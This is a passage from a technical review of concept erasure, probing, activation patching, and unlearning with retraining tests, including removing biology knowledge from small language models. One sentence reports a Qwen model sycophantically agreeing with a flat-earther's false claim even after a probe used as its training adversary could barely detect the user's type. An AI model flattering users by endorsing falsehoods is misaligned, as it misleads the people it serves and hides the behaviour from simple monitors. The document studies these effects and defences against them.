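This works because the vectors pair up exactly. If x₃ accounted for three quarters of the men and x₄ for one quarter, the same pairing would reveal something about gender. The editor could fix this by sending x₃ to the first new vector two thirds of the time and to the second the rest of the time. Men would then be split equally between the two, as women are, but the randomness would destroy some extra information.

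To pair vectors like this, the editor has to know every possible vector and how common it is in each group. The theorem therefore assumes a finite set of vectors. It also assumes that no vector occurs in more than one group. On artificial data that met these conditions and had matching distributions, the method reached the limit. Real vectors can have thousands of coordinates and rarely repeat, so the researchers had to estimate the distributions of word vectors and of text vectors from an OpenAI model. In these experiments, the method hid gender and religion better than the alternatives they tested, but the proof of independence does not carry over to estimated distributions.

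Belrose and colleagues doubt that any practical method can stop every decoder from recovering a property while preserving the rest of the vector, unless its designers know in detail how the data arose. They conjecture that, in the worst case, erasing a property is at least as hard as extracting it, and extraction can be infeasible when the property is encrypted.

### Nonlinear erasure in practice

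Several methods use training to approximate independence. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learned a projection that makes the classes' whole distributions similar, not just their averages. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples using a similarity function for pairs of vectors. For the function they chose, it is a theorem that the true discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. But training only makes an estimate of the discrepancy small, so the evidence that the method works comes from probes.

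The table shows the accuracy of neural networks trained on the vectors before and after erasure, for the version that first removes the linear information with a variant of LEACE:

| Hidden property and dimensions kept | Property before | Property after | Random baseline | Main task before | Main task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in word vectors, 125 | 100% | 51.8% | 50% | – | – |
| Gender in biographies, 50 | 99.4% | 54.1% | 53.5% | 80.0% | 54.1% |
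| Gender in biographies, 150 | 99.4% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 80.0% | 65.5% |
| Race in tweets (judged by dialect), 15 | 88.0% | 57.2% | 50% | 75.8% | 70.2% |

The main task is to predict profession from the biographies and sentiment from the tweets. When gender was almost completely hidden, accuracy on professions fell by 26 percentage points. The networks still predicted gender with accuracy 0.6 points above the baseline. With about 100,000 test biographies, that difference is too large to be due to chance, so a little information about gender probably remained.

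*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder whose decoder receives the property as a separate input. The encoder therefore doesn't need to store the property for accurate reconstruction, and a penalty on statistical dependence pushes it to leave the property out.

They proved that an encoding independent of the property retains as much information about the original vector as any such encoding can, provided the reconstruction is perfect. The limit is the same as in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*: H(X|A), the entropy of the vector X given the property A. The proof assumes that the data are discrete and that everything worth keeping in the vector is independent of the property.

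Simai and colleagues describe these conditions as sufficient for "perfect nonlinear guardedness". Their theorem shows that an encoder that meets both conditions has lost no information unnecessarily. It does not show that training removes the property, because independence is one of the conditions, and they acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to meet both.

Their evidence about trained encoders again comes from probes. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, probes predicted gender with about 56% accuracy and profession with about 74%, a much better trade-off than in the table. On vectors from a LLaMA model, the figures were about 63% and 81%, so the probes could still recover a good deal of information about gender.

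### Erased overall, readable within each class

Even when a representation is fully independent of a property, an attacker who has other information may still be able to infer the property. Parikh and colleagues' probes of Dutch census data could barely predict a person's group overall, but did much better among people with the same outcome. He and colleagues proved that, for a yes-or-no property and a yes-or-no task, a representation can't hide the property both overall and among people with the same outcome if the property and the task are associated and the representation stays useful for the task.

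In the main example, a hospital shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. It wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs are closely associated. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that half of the patients have a collapsed lung, and that 90% of these patients and 10% of the others have a tube. Let the representation be one number with these values:

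| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.2 | 1 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.8 | 0 |

Patients with a tube average 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.1. Patients without one also average 0.1, so the number guards tube status against linear predictors. It still carries information about the diagnosis, because patients with a collapsed lung have a higher average than the others. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the number to determine tube status without error, since it is 0.8 lower for patients with a tube than for other patients with the same diagnosis.

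The general proof splits the covariance between the vector and tube status into two components:

Cov(z, tube) = average covariance within each diagnosis + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Here q is the share of patients with a collapsed lung, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors for patients with and without one, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of those two groups with a tube. Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If the vectors still carry a linear signal about the diagnosis, and the diagnosis is associated with tubes, the last term is not zero. The covariance within at least one of the two groups must then be nonzero to cancel it.

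He and colleagues proved a similar result for full independence. If a representation is independent of tube status but informative about an associated diagnosis, it must reveal something about tube status to anyone who knows the diagnosis. Both proofs cover only yes-or-no tasks, so they do not settle whether a vector that hides gender but helps predict one of 28 professions must reveal gender among people in the same profession.

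The usual checks missed this on 19,237 real X-rays. After LEACE, a linear probe on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for tube status. The best attack on new vectors reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the vectors seemed to add nothing. But an attacker who also knew the diagnosis could distinguish patients with and without a tube within the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure.

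On CelebA, LEACE left even more, with an AUROC within each class between 0.860 and 0.900 and at least 91% of the original advantage over chance. These leaks are mostly nonlinear, so they reflect the limits of linear erasure as well as the conflict in the proof.

He and colleagues also tested a version of LEACE that makes the averages equal within each diagnosis instead of overall. By design, it leaves in any information about tubes that the diagnosis provides. This version preserved much more of the vectors' usefulness. A linear probe that detects collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.731 after ordinary LEACE and 0.907 with no erasure.

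When both versions were fitted on the same vectors the attacker received, a logistic regression given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after ordinary LEACE. After the new version, it scored 0.502 and 0.483, which is about chance. On new patients, the new version's linear guarantee held only approximately. Few patients without a collapsed lung have a tube, so the estimate for that group relied on about 100 examples in 768 dimensions. Attacks allowed to use neural networks still reached 0.767 within each diagnosis, almost the same as after ordinary LEACE.

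## Whether the model uses the information or can relearn it

A restricted decoder shows what an outside reader can recover from a network's activations, the vectors it computes for a given input. It doesn't show whether the network itself uses the information, or whether an ability has been permanently removed. To test for use, researchers have to delete the information (called ablation) or change it, and see whether the network's output changes. To test for permanent removal, they have to train the network again and measure how quickly the ability returns.

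### Present but unused

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave language models a simple memory task. The prompt assigns a word such as "apple" to KEY1, adds filler text, assigns another word to KEY2, adds more filler, and then asks for the value of KEY1. When each stretch of filler was 256 tokens long, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20% of 800 trials. In 64% of its errors, it chose a wrong word from the roughly 50 possible answers. A linear probe trained on the model's last-layer vectors from these trials alone identified the correct word with 73.9% accuracy.

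Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. A probe on the model's input layer scored only 0.019, so any imbalance in how often each word was the correct answer explains very little of the result. The result varies a lot between settings. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy was 0.390. In a harder task, where the prompt reassigns the same name several times and asks for its first value, it was 0.354 with 256 tokens and 0.124 with 512.

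Karim and colleagues define two quantities. Let V be the correct word, H the last-layer vector, and Y the possible answer that the model scores highest:

available information = I(V;H)

used information = I(V;Y)

Y is computed from H, so by the data processing inequality the model can't use more information than is available. If a probe's predictions have more mutual information with V than Y does, some of the available information is unused. Converting the accuracies into information gives about 0.45 nats for the model's answers and 2.32 for the probe's. But the conversion gives only lower bounds, so the model may have used more than 0.45 nats. The researchers offer the probe's figure as a rough guide.

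"Unused" is also slightly too strong, because the information may well have raised the correct word's probability, but not enough to make it the model's answer. In a similar run, the correct word scored on average 1.81 lower than the best wrong word, which makes it about a sixth as probable.

*Representation in large language models* draws a related philosophical distinction between carrying information and carrying it in a way that the system can exploit. A successful probe establishes only that the information is there. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and a traveller can exploit it by using the map to choose a route. Someone who could use the map only to soak up spilled milk could not exploit that information, although the map would still carry it. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but nobody uses that information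 to navigate. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if the system can exploit the information, if doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and if the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

The philosopher Harding tied representation to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* objects that a city map should help explain a traveller's success on any route, not just one. The memory task shows why this matters for experiments. When Karim and colleagues repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B's score with 1,024 tokens of filler rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can use this kind of information but often fails to when it is far away. A test at one distance could therefore suggest that the model uses the information or that it doesn't, depending on the distance chosen.

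### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, directly tests whether a network uses a property. If it does, deleting the property by iterative nullspace projection should lower performance more than deleting the same number of random directions.

The table shows four of the six properties they tested. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

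| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | BERT after deleting the property | BERT after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe could recover phrase boundaries well, but deleting them did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to BERT was only 0.085, though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well. The phrase boundary result matches Huang and Chang's finding that probes could recover information their vision network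 did not use.

Accuracy was high in this experiment because BERT could see the words it was predicting. During its original training, the words it had to predict were hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. It fell to 56.9% when they deleted information about where phrases start and to 56.2% when they deleted information about where phrases end. Deleting random directions instead gave 57.5% and 57.3%. BERT may therefore have made slight use of this information in the task it was trained for.

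A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the deletion may remove other information that correlates with the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the true value of the property as an extra input and retrained its output layer. For broad parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the loss of the property was enough to explain the fall. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the deletion had removed much other information. Some of the recovery may have come from the retraining itself.

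Dobrzeniecka and colleagues later found much smaller falls in BERT's accuracy using mean projection, which deletes far fewer directions than the original method. Much of the original damage therefore probably came from deleting more directions than necessary.

If deleting a property has no effect, the network may still be using a nonlinear form of it that iterative projection missed. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that even after linear erasure, a probe that uses squares and products of coordinates could sometimes recover the concept.

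For the same reason, it is risky to infer that a network doesn't use information because a probe can't find it. A probe tests only one place with one kind of decoder. Elazar and colleagues' claim that a model cannot be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance holds if the information is absent from every route to the output. In Santos-Grueiro (2026), *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, a Qwen model still sycophantically agreed with a false claim when talking to a flat-earther, after a probe of its last layer could barely tell a flat-earther from a scientist. Santos-Grueiro suggests that such behaviour can persist because other pathways carry the information. The probe was also the adversary used in training, so a newly trained probe might have found the information in the same layer.

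### When the intervention creates the effect

Experiments that change the information can also mislead researchers. In activation patching, a common method, researchers run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save the vector from one component, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

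Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the vector alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and z_A and z_B are the vectors for the two prompts, the patched vector is

z_B + (v · z_A − v · z_B)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second can change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. Let

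z_A = (1, 0) and z_B = (−1, 0)

and patch the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections of z_A and z_B onto v differ by √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to z_B and gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has on either prompt, and the answer changes. Replacing the whole vector would have given (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer.

A probe would also support the wrong conclusion here, because the projection onto v distinguishes the two prompts perfectly. Changing this projection also changes the answer, yet the network uses neither coordinate to tell the prompts apart. The example suggests a simple check, which is to patch each coordinate separately and then the whole vector. In this example, none of these patches changes the answer.

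Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a real language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. They used gradient descent to search for a direction in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. According to figures quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching that direction reduced the correct name's advantage by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Such layers multiply a long vector by a matrix that maps many directions to zero, so a search can use many directions that don't affect the layer's output.

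They also used the effect to explain an earlier finding that a small change to one weight matrix can make a model state a new fact, even if the old fact did not seem to be stored there. The edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the old fact was stored.

Patching one direction is not always misleading. Makelov and colleagues found another direction, in the main stream of vectors passed between layers, and confirmed with further experiments that the model uses it for the name task. They acknowledge that the illusion could be described differently, as a component containing two real signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one, but they think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the effects of these patches can still be meaningful.

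The 2026 paper notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than patching the whole vector, so a gap between the two effects doesn't prove that the direction's effect is an illusion. It also notes that the patch never moves a vector further than the natural difference between the two prompts, so checking for unusually large changes won't necessarily reveal a dormant pathway.

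### Why removal needs a retraining test

The tests so far leave the network's weights unchanged, but anyone who has the weights can train them further, and this may restore an ability that seemed lost. Suppose a language model needs ten layers to answer questions about viruses, and a developer scrambles one of them. A decoder placed after the scrambled layer may find nothing, and the model may get every question wrong. But the other nine layers still work, so a little training may be enough to repair the scrambled one.

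The restricted decoder test deliberately excludes relearning. Cloud and colleagues blocked their certificate's gradients so that training the certificate could not put digits back into the encoding. A relearning test lets the gradients through and measures how much training it takes to restore the ability.

Relearning an ability does not in itself mean the edit failed, because a model that never had the ability can learn it too. The natural comparison is a new model trained without the relevant data (data filtering). If the edited model relearns the ability much faster than the new model learns it, the edited model probably retained something useful.

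### Removing trees from a story model

Cloud and colleagues ran this test on a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. They tried to remove its ability to predict stories that contain the words "tree", "forest" or "woodland", or their plurals. These made up a fifth of the data and were called the forget set. Their method has three steps:

1. Expand: add 64 neurons to each of the first five layers.
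2. Route: train the model from scratch on all the stories, but weaken or reverse the original neurons' learning in those layers on words typical of the forget set. The new neurons learn normally.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on 64 other stories to repair general damage.

For the word "tree", the mask multiplied the gradient at the original neurons by −0.75, which trains them to predict the word worse. The mask was milder for "bird", which is about four times as common in the forget set as elsewhere, and it barely changed the gradient for "the".

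To test whether the removal lasted, the researchers retrained the model on 64 stories from the forget set and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other stories of that kind. They compared the method with data filtering and with RMU, which trains a finished model to produce corrupted internal vectors on the forget set.

When every forget story was labelled, RMU raised the loss most at first, but retraining undid most of its effect. Data filtering was the most robust to retraining. Gradient routing was only about as robust as RMU after a correction for its general drop in quality, though combining the two worked better than either alone.

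The order changed when some forget stories were unlabelled and treated as ordinary stories. Gradient routing then beat data filtering both before and after retraining. A filtered model learns about trees from every story the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues propose that the new neurons in a routed model become good at predicting tree stories and also help with the unlabelled ones, which leaves the original neurons less to learn. They call this absorption. A control model with extra neurons but no routing hardly changed when they deleted those neurons, so the routing caused the effect.

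Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. Samples from versions trained on more stories show why a high loss is hard to interpret. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a filtered model wrote fluently about a shiny character named Bob, apparently without having learned what an oak tree is. The routed model continued with "So one day it got a yummy", and in another sample it put squirrels on a branch. These are only a few samples, but they suggest that some of the routed model's higher loss came from broken language, and that it still associated oak trees with squirrels and branches.

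The researchers also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million parameters by routing 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two of the biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on the biology set and 0.03 on web text. The remaining difference suggests that some of the removal was specific to biology, but retraining on only two texts is a very mild attack.

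### Relearning biology

A follow-up from December 2025 used a much harder relearning test. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats the articles in three ways:

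- Biology articles update only the reserved weights.
- A random tenth of the other articles run with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- The remaining articles train the whole model normally.

After training, the developers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The earlier method blocked gradients at the activations, which also changed the gradients that reached other layers. The new method calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the updates to weights that biology data should not affect. Shilov and colleagues found that this did less damage to the rest of the model and left less biology knowledge in it.

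They compared it with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They then retrained all the weights on an equal mix of biology and other text until the loss on biology matched that of a model trained on the unfiltered data. The table also shows how much each method worsened performance on other subjects, measured as the share of training compute the unfiltered model could have gone without and still matched that method's final loss.

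| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Compute lost on related subjects | Compute lost on general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | – | – |
| Weak filter | 325 | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean that filtering improved the model on general subjects, because the model was trained with the same compute on fewer kinds of article. Selective gradient masking made the model slightly worse, and the paper reports the penalty as 5% in one place and 6% in another. But the masked model retained more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strictly filtered model, and its loss on biology was higher than with either filter.

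RMU's effect disappeared much sooner than any other method's. Each step contained about 260,000 tokens of biology, so RMU's effect was gone after 13 million tokens, about a tenth of the biology in the original training data. The masked model needed 92 million, or about two thirds. The difference between the masked model's 350 steps and the weak filter's 325 is too small to show much about whether masking is more robust.

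A model might also relearn more slowly because it is worse overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their loss on general subjects was close to the masked model's. The masked model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model did. However, the masked model's loss on biology fell faster at first, which the researchers take as a sign that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

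Another possible explanation is that the masked model had learned little biology in the first place. Even before the deletion, its loss on biology was no better than that of an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. With looser masking, this compute penalty was 30% before the deletion and 88% afterwards. That increase is clearer evidence that the deletion itself removed something, but the relearning figures in the table come from the model with stricter masking.

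The researchers measured the effect of missing labels in a smaller experiment, with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled and then tried to remove Spanish from the model. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so by this measure less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

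All these results use loss as a stand-in for ability because the models were too small for useful tests of dangerous knowledge. A relearning test also covers only attackers who change the weights. An attacker could instead paste the missing biology into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering is.
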